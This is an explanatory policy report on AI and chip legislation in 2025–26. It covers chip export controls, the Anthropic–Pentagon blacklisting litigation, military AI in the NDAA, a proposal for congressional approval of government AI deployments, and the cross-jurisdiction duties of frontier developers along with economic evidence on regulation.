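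Under the original version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), Congress could stop a chip sale only by enacting a joint resolution, which the president can veto. A president whose administration had just approved the sale would probably veto the resolution, so opponents would need two-thirds of both chambers to override. Congress has a similar power over arms sales but has never blocked one with it. The main benefit would be that committees would see the buyer, the quantity and the government's reasoning before the chips shipped.

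The original version also shows how chip companies can design around a technical threshold. It covers data center chips with a "total processing performance" of 2,400 or more if their computing power is packed densely enough. This score is the number of trillions of operations a chip performs per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay just under the limit:

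148 × 16 = 2,368

But the H20 can move about 4,000 gigabytes of data per second to and from its memory, which makes it very good at running trained models. The bill therefore also covers any data center chip that can move at least 1,400 gigabytes per second.

The **Chip Security Act** is meant to curb smuggling by having the Commerce Department require companies to track the advanced chips they ship abroad, by location or by inventory. One method is to send a chip a signal from a server in a known place and time the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip from a server in Singapore takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometers away. That rules out Beijing, which is more than 4,000 kilometers from Singapore.

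In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the version of the bill a House committee passed in March gave the government a year to start requiring such measures and would have accepted "periodic" inspections instead. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point about inspections is sound, because a buyer who knows when inspectors are coming has time to hide the evidence.

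The **MATCH Act** covers the machines that make chips. American companies already face tight limits on selling them to China, but suppliers in the Netherlands and Japan face looser ones. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, says Chinese chipmakers have used this gap to import hundreds of older lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. By printing each layer in several passes, the chipmakers can make finer circuits than the machines were designed for. The bill would give allied governments 150 days to match American controls. After that, ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains, the United States would claim the right to restrict the machines itself because they all rely on some American technology.

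Negotiators softened the MATCH Act. An earlier version would have banned the Dutch company ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but the final text would require it to get American permission first. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the final text would still stop exports of several critical tools that China can buy now.

These measures would not stop a Chinese company from renting chips in another country. A Commerce Department rule that took effect in November restricts chip sales to overseas data centers that rent significant amounts of computing to companies based in China. The defense bill would require the department to control remote access through licenses, which would make the policy harder for a later administration to drop.

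### The case for controls and the industry's objections

Supporters of chip export controls argue that computing power largely determines who can build the most capable models, and that China would use them for its military. They also argue that the controls could improve safety, because American developers with a comfortable lead could spend a few months on testing, and Congress could regulate them with less fear that China would overtake them. The safety argument depends on developers using their lead for testing, which they may not do because their closest rivals are usually other American companies.

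Chip companies have fought the controls for years. In 2025 Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority over Chinese ones. Nextgov's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025) reported that Microsoft, which buys large numbers of chips, supported the act. Congress left the act out of that year's defense bill. In September 2026 Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or weaken the new provisions, according to Mills's *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (2026).

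Shepardson and Freifeld report that the provisions gained support after revelations about a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former executive of the company Megaspeed. US officials have accused the former executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Huang told Congress in early December that he had not shared sensitive information. He also acknowledged that people smuggle computers with Nvidia chips into China.

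The industry's best argument is about the long-run effects of export bans. Huang has often said that bans push Chinese companies to buy from Huawei and build their software around its chips. Nvidia would lose sales that help pay for its research, and the United States would lose influence over how China develops AI. In a related opinion column, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, former congressman Todd Tiahrt (2026) urges Congress to protect American technology without harming the chip industry.

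The immediate cost to Nvidia looks modest, since it has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although Faisal reports that it earned $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips. ASML has more to lose because it expects about 20 percent of its revenue this year to come from China, though the MATCH Act would affect only part of that. Nvidia announced on November 30 that it would require some foreign customers to install software that can locate its chips for US government audits, which makes it harder to argue that tracking is impractical.

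### How earlier controls worked

Chinese companies have found ways around every round of controls. After the first, Nvidia designed the H800 chip to comply with the rules, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 of them. The United States banned exports of the H800 to China in October 2023, but DeepSeek could keep the chips it had. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC had made on older imported machines, the kind of workaround that supporters of the MATCH Act describe.

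The controls have still reduced China's supply of chips. A Commerce Department official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia was selling millions. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip ban, not money. Scarcity may have encouraged Chinese developers to use computation more efficiently, and they have kept releasing models not far behind the leading American ones.

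Smuggling makes up part of the shortfall. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in 2025, for the Center for a New American Security, that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody tracks the chips. If the middle estimate is about right, the number of smuggled chips was equivalent to most of Huawei's maximum annual output, so better tracking could matter nearly as much as a stricter ban.

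Controls also hurt American companies. In a 2024 paper, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York studied American suppliers whose Chinese customers had come under export controls. They found that the suppliers' share prices fell by about 2.5 percent on average after the announcements, a loss of some $130 billion in market value. The suppliers also became less profitable, employed fewer people, and didn't find enough new customers elsewhere to replace those they lost. The study didn't measure the security benefits of the controls, so it can't show whether those benefits outweighed the losses.

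China can retaliate too. In July, it called the three chip bills a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Retaliation is a credible threat because China refines most of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets, motors and some chipmaking equipment. In October 2025, it announced sweeping export controls on rare earths, then suspended most of them weeks later as part of a trade truce in which the United States also suspended one of its own export rules.

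## Limits on the government's own use of AI

The US government uses frontier models for intelligence, police work and war, and buys them from the companies that legislators want to regulate. Laws written for those companies mostly don't control how officials use the models. In 2026 a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon showed how few legal limits there are on that use.

### Exemptions for the state

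The EU's AI Act does not cover systems that serve only military, defense or national security purposes, and South Korea's act has a similar exemption. California's SB 53 binds developers that sell to the federal government, but its definition of catastrophic risk excludes the "lawful activity of the federal government". The White House budget office requires federal agencies to test AI before relying on it for decisions with serious consequences, but it exempts national security systems.

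These exemptions exist for practical reasons. The EU's treaties leave national security to member countries, a US state can't tell the federal government how to fight, and most AI regulators have no clearance to inspect a classified system. These reasons justify giving oversight to another body, such as Congress, but not going without it. A company that misuses AI can lose customers or face a lawsuit, but people under secret surveillance usually don't know they have anything to complain about.

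### What "any lawful use" allows

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's model, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which usually means the use of weapons that select and attack people without a human decision. These limits were only written terms, and Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude or switch it off.

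In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the department's head, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. That clause lets the government use a model for anything the law doesn't prohibit, so the clause protects people only as well as existing law does.

Existing law leaves large gaps on surveillance. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police usually need a warrant to get long-term records of a phone's location from the phone company. Agencies have bought similar data from brokers without a warrant, and a bill to stop this passed the House in 2024 but not the Senate. An agency could use AI to combine such purchases with public records and track millions of people without clearly breaking any law. The main limit on the use of AI in weapons is a Pentagon directive requiring "appropriate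 levels of human judgment over the use of force", which the department can rewrite on its own.

Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It argued that surveillance law did not anticipate AI, and that Claude was not reliable enough to make lethal decisions alone. The Pentagon replied that a supplier should not choose which lawful operations the military may conduct. Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the talks, said Anthropic had suggested that officials call the company in real time to request an exception. If so, the arrangement would have been unworkable in battle. Thayer (2026) defends the government's position in general terms in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that a vendor that reserves control over lawful military uses leaves commanders unsure what they can rely on.

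### The blacklisting of Anthropic

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave him three days to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would either label it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off, or use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since a company that endangers national security would not also be essential to it.

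Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, his announcement would have barred a company that sewed Army uniforms from using Claude for its payroll.

Anthropic stood to lose far more from the contractor ban than from the loss of its Pentagon agreement, which was worth up to $200 million over two years. The company told the court that the government's measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and the government offered no evidence against this.

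Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws, and Congress assigned challenges under the newer one to the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore had to sue in two places, winning in San Francisco and losing in Washington.

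| | San Francisco trial court, August 27 | Washington appeals court, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 2010 defense procurement law | 2018 supply chain law |
| What counts as a risk | Sabotage or subversion by an "adversary" | Manipulation by "any person", whatever the motive |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Blocked the 2010-law designation, the contractor ban and the order to civilian agencies | Upheld the exclusion from Pentagon systems |

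The judges split partly because the laws differed and partly because they disagreed about the government's motive, which decided the free speech claim. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin relied on the government's statements. In the four-page memo justifying the designation, Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was "increasingly hostile" in the press. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

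The appeals court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one (Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the court reasoned that Anthropic can't alter a model the Pentagon has already installed, but it decides how to train the next one, and the military can't keep using an old model forever. The majority accepted that Anthropic meant well but held that its motives didn't matter.

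The point about future versions is sound, but it applies to every developer, so the Pentagon could use it to exclude almost any AI supplier whose terms it disliked. Judge Karen Henderson warned in her dissent that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between agreeing to the secretary's demands and risking the label. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) similarly complains on the technology industry's behalf that the ruling leaves contractors more uncertain.

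Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse thinks a rehearing is likely, because the full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026)).

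Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not stop the government from using AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Both sides agree that the Pentagon can buy from another company, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the February break. A company's terms bind only its own customers, so a limit that covers every supplier has to come from Congress.

### Bans, human decisions and reports

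The most direct approach is to ban specific uses. *S. 4495* (2024), a bipartisan U.S. Senate bill on how federal agencies buy and use AI, would have barred agencies from using AI to infer people's emotions from their faces or to score their trustworthiness. It cleared a committee but never became law.

In 2019 San Francisco barred its agencies from using facial recognition, then had to amend the law months later because it had accidentally covered employees' phones that unlock with a face. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that the city's police had asked other agencies to run facial recognition searches for them. To avoid similar problems, a federal ban on mass surveillance would have to specify how many people count as "mass" and whether an agency can buy the results from a contractor.

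A law can instead **require a human decision**. In the defense act of December 2024, Congress declared it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires human action, but it attached no penalty. For non-nuclear weapons, the military has given its own assurance that humans make the final decisions when it uses AI in the Iran conflict, Fox News reported.

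How much a human decision protects anyone depends on how much time the person has. If an AI system proposed 400 targets in a ten-hour shift and one officer reviewed them all, the officer would have 90 seconds for each:

36,000 seconds ÷ 400 = 90 seconds

A useful rule would also have to settle what the officer must see and how the military records the reasons for each approval.

Congress often prefers to **require reports**. The same 2024 act requires the Pentagon to report every year through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. Reports preserve secrecy and don't delay operations, but an agency can comply without revealing much. The 2010 procurement law, for example, required Hegseth to determine that no milder measure would work before designating Anthropic, and to explain the designation to congressional committees. His letters to the committees did not describe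 any milder measures he had considered.

### Military AI in the fiscal 2027 defense bill

The annual defense bill was the obvious place for Congress to respond, and the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged legislators to use it. A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons over the summer (Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026)). Field's *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (2026) saw both chambers' versions of the bill as partly an effort to check the Pentagon's power over policy.

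The negotiated text of December 8, which also contains the chip provisions, has four relevant sections in its titles on procurement and research (the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026)):

- Section 113 covers standards for networked, autonomous weapons that defend against small drones.
- Section 226 covers how autonomously the Navy's crewless ships must be able to operate.
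- Section 234 creates a pilot program for software that protects the data in AI systems.
- Section 241 requires a plan and report on reconnaissance units built around drones, and on autonomous capabilities.

These sections mainly concern acquiring autonomous equipment that works. A technical standard can also restrict a weapon, for example by requiring that an operator be able to stop it, but none of the four sections deals with surveillance of Americans. Any limits that negotiators kept on the military's use of AI would more likely be in the later titles on general policy and cyber operations, where Congress put last year's AGI provision. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA*, a one-page summary of the bill, promises to accelerate autonomous systems and mentions no limits on AI.

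### Approval before deployment

In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, O'Keefe (2026) proposes that the executive get Congress's approval before using AI for the work most open to abuse. The title comes from the Senate's constitutional power to confirm senior officials.

O'Keefe starts with the limits of rules written in advance. An AI system that combined tax forms, camera footage and purchased data to look for crimes might find thousands that investigators had missed. A president could also use it to investigate political opponents and spare allies. Whether that happened would depend on many small design choices, such as who can start a search and whether the system records it. Congress can't foresee all of these choices, and even an AI system that strictly obeyed the law could exploit gaps in it. Judging one finished design is easier, just as senators can assess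 a nominee's character without writing a legal definition of good character.

The proposal would work as follows:

1. Congress lists "Protected Use Cases", such as criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments inside the country.
2. It prohibits AI in those areas by default, but approves testing and some low-risk kinds of AI in advance.
3. Agencies build and test prototypes with money from Congress, and brief the relevant committees as they go.
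4. The president sends Congress a detailed proposal, covering the system, its test results and safeguards, who may use it and for what.
5. The two branches negotiate, and Congress passes an ordinary law that permits this one deployment. The law can include an expiration date and list which later changes need no new vote.
6. Congress monitors the system. Officials and vendors who willfully break the rules face civil and criminal penalties.

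O'Keefe also argues that AI weakens an old check on presidents. Soldiers and civil servants can refuse an illegal order, and may go to prison if they obey it. Developers could build AI systems that always obey, and a few such systems might eventually do the work of a whole department. Choosing the system would then matter as much as choosing the official in charge.

The main strength of O'Keefe's plan is that it makes an agency wait when Congress does nothing. Under a reporting requirement, the agency can go ahead unless Congress passes a law to stop it, and the president can veto that law.

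The exception for low-risk AI needs a careful definition. O'Keefe suggests that it could cover "narrow" systems because they are unlikely to replace many civil servants. But police can abuse narrow systems such as facial recognition without replacing anyone.

### Speed, secrecy and command

The executive's most practical objection is delay. If Congress took nine months to approve a system and developers released a better model every four, the approved model would be two generations old by the time agencies could use it. O'Keefe would let agencies keep testing while waiting for approval and make routine changes, such as security fixes, without another vote. A new model is a much bigger change, but Congress could let agencies substitute any model that passed the same tests, provided the tests were good enough to catch new problems. It could also allow emergency use for a few weeks, with immediate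 notice to both parties' leaders.

Officials would also object that describing a system to Congress could reveal it to adversaries. But Congress already handles secret intelligence programs through classified annexes to its bills. O'Keefe also proposes a new congressional office with cleared staff and secure computers to examine classified systems. The public would still have to trust a small group of legislators and their staff.

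The objection about command is that only the president, whom the Constitution makes commander in chief, should direct military operations. This argument was strong against Anthropic, an unelected company, but it is weaker against Congress, because the Constitution also empowers Congress to make rules for the armed forces. Congress has used that power since 1878 to restrict the Army's role in domestic law enforcement. O'Keefe's suggested list is also mostly domestic, so it would not affect most battlefield uses, including autonomous weapons abroad, one of the two uses in the Anthropic dispute.

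The objection O'Keefe takes most seriously is that Congress might not be able to do the job. A Senate filibuster, for example, could block a useful system. Congress could guarantee each proposal a vote by a fixed date, as it has done for trade agreements. The new office he proposes would give each party its own technical staff, along with some shared nonpartisan experts. But Congress would first have to pass the default prohibition, and a president who opposed the limits could veto it.

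## What the responses share, where they differ and what they cost

Congress, California, the EU, South Korea and Japan have responded differently to the same small group of developers. Most of their laws are too new for anyone to have measured what they achieve, but we can compare their designs and estimate some of their costs.

| Response | Level | What triggers it | Main duty | Who checks | Strongest sanction | Updating or expiry |
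|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Technology Assessment (closed 1995) | Federal | A committee's request | Explain a technology and the policy options | A board drawn equally from both parties | None | Congress decides its funding yearly |
| SB 53 (in force) | State | 10^26 operations; main duties also need $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework | California's attorney general | $1 million per violation | A state department recommends changes yearly |
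| AI Act, model chapter (in force) | EU | Heavier duties from 10^25 operations, or by designation | Assess and reduce systemic risk | AI Office | Removal from the market | The Commission can change the threshold, subject to a veto |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act (in force) | National | Safety duties from 10^26 operations, with two other conditions | Manage risks and report to the ministry | Science ministry | Suspension of the service | The government can amend its decree |
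| Japan's AI promotion act (in force) | National | Developing or using AI | Cooperate with the government | Government ministries | None | The government must review the act |
| FRONTIER Act, July text (bill) | Federal | 10^26 operations; more duties as revenue and spending rise | Framework, audits and verification | Auditors and verifiers that developers pay | Emergency halt, with prison for defying it | Thresholds can only rise; orders expire |
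| Sanders–Casar ban (announced) | Federal | A system that matches people across many tasks | Don't build it | A new agency | 20 years in prison; dissolution of the company | The wider pause ends once the agency has rules and reviews |
| Freeze on state laws (June draft) | Federal | A state law on AI development | States must not enforce it | Courts | The state law has no effect | Ends after three years |
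| Chip provisions (negotiated bill) | Federal | Selling advanced chips to China | Don't sell, or get a license | Commerce Department | Prosecution under export law | The Blackwell ban ends after 18 months |
| O'Keefe's approval plan (proposal) | Federal | Government use of AI in listed areas | Get Congress's approval first | Congress | Civil and criminal penalties | Each approval can have an end date |

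The harshest penalties for developers are all in proposals that no legislature has passed. Among the laws in force, only the EU's and South Korea's could be used to take a model off the market, and South Korea has suspended most enforcement until at least January 2027.

The rules for developers are more alike than they appear in the table. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington research institution CSIS, compares nine texts, including six state bills, the EU's Code of Practice and a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed in Seoul in 2024. All nine call on developers to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, and assess and reduce their models' risks.

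The agreement among these nine texts on a safety framework does not show that such frameworks prevent accidents. It is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the texts did not develop independently. Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 in California and then helped lead the drafting of the EU's code. Rishi Bommasani worked on both the code and California's expert report, and the same few companies lobbied everywhere. CSIS finds that the bills that became law mostly mirrored what leading developers were already doing.

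The consensus can also shift quickly. CSIS's analysis, which ends in June 2026, concludes that requiring a way to shut models down had lost support. The attack on Hugging Face came a month later, and by November both a House bill and Governor Newsom's recommendations included such a requirement.

The texts differ more in which models they cover. According to CSIS, Epoch AI tracked three models trained with more than 10^26 operations as of May 2026, and about fifteen trained with 10^25 to 10^26. The EU's heavier duties therefore applied to about 18 known models, while the threshold in most American texts covered three. The true numbers are probably higher, since many developers no longer publish their training figures.

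### One model under four laws

Suppose an American company trains a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^26 operations and earns $600 million a year. To work out its duties, some other facts have to be assumed:

- The company sells access to the model in California, the EU and South Korea.
- The $600 million is last year's revenue, including affiliates, and nearly all of it comes from AI services.
- Over the past three years, the company earned $1 billion and spent $2 billion on AI development.
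- It has signed the EU's Code of Practice.
- South Korea's science ministry agrees that the model is state of the art and could have broad and serious effects.
- Congress has passed the July version of the FRONTIER Act unchanged, and its deadlines have all arrived.

In **California**, the company has to publish a safety framework and, when it releases the model, a transparency report. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists what goes into the report, from the release date and supported languages to the results of catastrophic risk assessments. The company also has to summarize the risks from internal use for the state. It does not have to use an outside evaluator.

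In the **EU**, its work starts much earlier. If training ran at a steady pace for 90 days, the model would pass the EU's threshold on the third day:

90 days × 10^25 ÷ (3 × 10^26) = 3 days

The company has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that this will happen, so it would probably give notice when it planned the training run. Before release it must evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, prepare technical documentation and a copyright policy, publish a summary of its training data and appoint a representative in the EU. Under the code, it must also send the AI Office a report and normally needs outside evaluators. CSIS points out that the company can skip the evaluators if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it can't find anyone qualified.

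**South Korea** requires the company to manage risks throughout the model's life, protect users and report to the science ministry on how it does so. It must also tell users that they are dealing with AI. Whether it needs a local representative depends on its revenue. According to Mondaq's *A Closer Look at Korea's Foundational AI Act*, the draft decree set thresholds of 1 trillion won (about $750 million) in total revenue, which the company does not reach, and 10 billion won (about $7.5 million) in revenue from AI services, which it easily passes. The US government's International Trade Administration advises American companies to check their duties before they launch in South Korea.

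Under the **FRONTIER Act**, the company is "large" but not "very large", because three years at its current revenue would bring in only $1.8 billion and the top tier requires $5 billion. It therefore needs no licensed verifier, but it must register and have a framework that meets federal minimum requirements, an outside audit every year and a report on the model by the day of release. The U.S. House text requires a privately held company to name everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it, and to pay $10,000 for each day it operates a frontier model without registering.

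None of the four laws makes the company wait for a government's permission before release.

If a thief copied the model's parameters a month after release and nobody had been hurt yet, the company would have to report the theft within 72 hours under the FRONTIER Act and within five days under the EU's code. South Korea's act requires the company to monitor and respond to accidents, but sets no deadline for reporting a single theft. California requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury. If the thief used the model to attack a hospital and a patient died, the company would have 15 days to report it to California, or 24 hours if more lives were in immediate danger.

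If the company sent a required report 30 days late, its maximum penalty would be $1 million in California, about $18 million in the EU and $30 million under the FRONTIER Act, which sets daily penalties. For a company of this size, the FRONTIER Act's penalties would exceed the EU's after 18 days. In South Korea the company would normally be fined only if it first defied an order, and then at most about $20,300.

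Small changes in the assumptions have large effects. With revenue of $490 million, the company would escape only California's main duties. If it had spent $900 million on AI development instead of $2 billion, it would escape the FRONTIER Act's audits. If it had trained the model with 8 × 10^25 operations, only the EU would still require it to manage catastrophic risks.

### What economists know about regulation and innovation

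Critics of these laws worry that thresholds and paperwork will discourage new ideas. A 2023 study of French companies by Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen gives some support for this. In France, a company takes on extra labor obligations, such as setting up a works council, when it reaches 50 employees. Larger companies are usually more likely to patent something, but the study found that the share that did so dropped just below 50 employees. When foreign demand for their products grew, companies just under the threshold also increased their patenting by much less than others did. A company with 48 employees has less to gain from an invention if making it would mean hiring five more people and taking on the extra obligations.

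The three economists used an economic model to estimate that the rules reduce innovation in France by 5 to 6 percent, about as much as a 2.5 percent tax on profits would. The estimate depends on the model's assumptions and on patents as a measure of innovation, though a good deal of innovation is never patented. The rules discouraged radical inventions much less, because a company that expects to grow far beyond 50 employees has no reason to stop at 49.

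A frontier developer is in much the same position as that fast-growing French company. It is unlikely to keep its revenue below $500 million to avoid publishing a framework, but it might stay below a compute threshold. A company planning a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations could get under California's limit by using 17 percent less computation, which would probably reduce the model's capability only slightly.

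Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018, is a closer comparison because it regulates digital products. Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that about a third of the apps disappeared after the law took effect, and that the number of new ones fell by half. They estimate that consumers lost, in the long run, about a third of the benefit they would otherwise have got from apps. Most of the apps that disappeared had few users, though nobody can tell in advance which small app will become popular. The study has no comparison group of apps clearly unaffected by the law, so other changes in the store could explain part of the drop. It also doesn't count the value of better privacy.

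Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared investment in technology start-ups in the EU and the United States before and after the law took effect. In their first results, from 2018, the number of deals in the EU fell by about 18 percent relative to the United States, and the average deal shrank by about 40 percent. These figures cover only the first few months, when some investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would behave. If investors moved money from Europe to America, the comparison also overstates the total loss of investment.

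These losses fell mainly on small companies, and some large ones gained. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites used about 15 percent fewer outside technology suppliers just after the law took effect, and that the market for those suppliers became 17 percent more concentrated, with Google gaining share. Websites' use of suppliers recovered by the end of the year.

These results suggest that compliance costs won't drive anyone out of business when the AI developers are few and very large, especially where the law exempts small companies. The costs might even protect the leaders from competitors. Large companies are more likely to respond by keeping products out of a market. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next multimodal model, which handles images as well as text, in the EU because the rules were too unpredictable. European start-ups that wanted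 to build on the model lost out even though the rules were not aimed at them.

Regulation can also change what companies invent. In the 1980s, American law required new coal plants to install equipment that removed most of the sulfur from their smoke. The economist David Popp found that inventors in that period made the equipment cheaper to run but no better at removing sulfur. In 1990, Congress let plants trade pollution permits, so they could profit from removing more sulfur, and inventors then made the equipment more effective. A law that rewarded AI developers for better safeguards might have a similar effect, but sulfur is far easier to measure than the chance of losing control of a model.

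Estimates for frontier AI laws themselves are scarce and rough. In 2025 Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, which usually favors light regulation, asked several language models to work out how many hours a company would need to comply with New York's RAISE Act. Their answers for the first year ranged from about 1,070 to 2,810 hours. At $200 an hour, the highest comes to:

2,810 × $200 = $562,000

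That is less than 0.1 percent of the hypothetical company's revenue. Language models' guesses are weak evidence, and these were based on the stricter bill that legislators passed in June 2025, before the governor had it amended. Even if the true figure were ten times as high, paperwork would be a minor expense for a company of this size.

Delay could cost much more. If the new model would raise the company's revenue by half, or $300 million a year, a 30-day wait for government tests would cost it about:

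$300 million × 30 ÷ 365 ≈ $25 million

A company that has to wait for approval before releasing a model might never earn back the revenue it loses, because a competitor's model could replace its own within months. The economic objection is therefore fairly weak against disclosure and incident reports, but much stronger against proposals to require approval before release. No study has yet measured how SB 53 or the EU's model chapter has affected innovation.

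### Gaske's trilemma

*Regulation Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Foundation Models* (Gaske, 2023) argues that a regulator can achieve only two of three aims for foundation models: innovation, low systemic risk and clear rules. Gaske adapted the idea from law professors Chris Brummer and Yesha Yadav, who wrote about financial technology. Clear rules that keep a market safe tend to be broad bans, which block new products. If clear rules are to leave room for new products, they tend to be simple and light, which lets risk build up. A regulator who wants both new products and safety needs a complicated set of rules and exemptions that companies struggle to follow.

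Gaske, who discloses work with a venture capital firm that focuses on AI, argues that competition between companies and countries already compels governments to protect innovation, so they can only choose between safety and clear rules. He would give up clear rules, because a failure in a widely used foundation model could spread to everything that depends on it. To compensate, he would hold developers liable for harm they could have prevented with known and practical methods.

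Several of the cases fit his account. SB 53 is fairly clear and hardly slows anyone down, but it did not require a report on the most serious known incident involving a frontier model. The EU tries to protect both innovation and safety, and it needed a long code of practice to explain what "assess and mitigate" means. Representative Jay Obernolte promised all three aims in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), saying the FRONTIER Act would protect Americans from catastrophe, give developers "clear rules of the road" and keep the country in the lead. The bill's size tiers are clear enough, but it has an unclear central safety standard, that benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk.

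Other cases fit less well, because a regime can evidently end up with only one of the three goals of safety, clarity and innovation. Sanders and Casar define superintelligence so broadly that it is hard to tell which systems they would ban, although a ban should be safe and clear in exchange for less innovation. Japan's duty to cooperate leaves plenty of room for innovation but is neither strict nor clear.

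Regulation of recombinant DNA is the best candidate for a regime that achieved all three of the trilemma's goals. The 1976 NIH guidelines set precise containment levels, no epidemic followed, and the biotechnology industry grew quickly. But the danger turned out to be small, so safety required little sacrifice. The trilemma probably matters most when a danger is both serious and poorly understood.

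It is also only a rule of thumb, because each aim is a matter of degree and most existing laws could do better on one without giving up much on the others. For example, California could require companies to report every theft of a frontier model's parameters, whether or not someone is hurt. That rule would be clearer than the current one, reduce risk, and add almost nothing to developers' costs. The choice becomes harder when a legislature has to decide whether to delay a release.

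Gaske's starting point is also open to dispute. Competition puts pressure on governments but does not determine their priorities. Supporters of a pause think the danger is serious enough to outweigh that pressure.

### Precaution, a lead or resilience

People who favor **precaution before AGI** want developers to show that a system is safe before they build or release it. They argue that society can recover from a delay but not from losing control of a system more capable than people. A simple calculation shows what this depends on. Suppose a year's delay would cost $1 trillion in lost benefits, and that the feared disaster is a pandemic that kills 10 million people, which by the usual government measure would cost about $130 trillion. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of the disaster by more than:

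$1 trillion ÷ $130 trillion ≈ 0.8 percentage points

For human extinction, the required reduction would be far smaller, but it is hard to show that a delay would lower the chance at all. A delay could help if researchers used the year to learn how to control such systems, but it could make things worse if a less careful developer abroad took the lead in the meantime.

Supporters of **light rules to keep a lead** think that second outcome is more likely. They expect AI to bring large gains in medicine, science and national defense, and they would rather correct mistakes later than try to predict them now. Arango (2025), in *A Legislative Foundation for Foundation Models*, points to the war in Ukraine, where AI-guided drones costing hundreds of dollars have destroyed equipment worth far more. He still wants Congress to pass measured legislation, but he fears that inflexible laws would stamp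 out innovation. The Trump administration goes further. According to CSIS, in March 2026 it recommended that Congress set a light national standard that would displace existing and future state AI laws.

Events have tested this position too. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model because it could find software flaws, and White House officials briefly considered requiring a review of such models before release but settled on a voluntary one. In June, however, the administration blocked foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. A government that hasn't set clear rules in advance may improvise stricter ones when a model alarms officials, and companies could find that harder to plan for than a statute.

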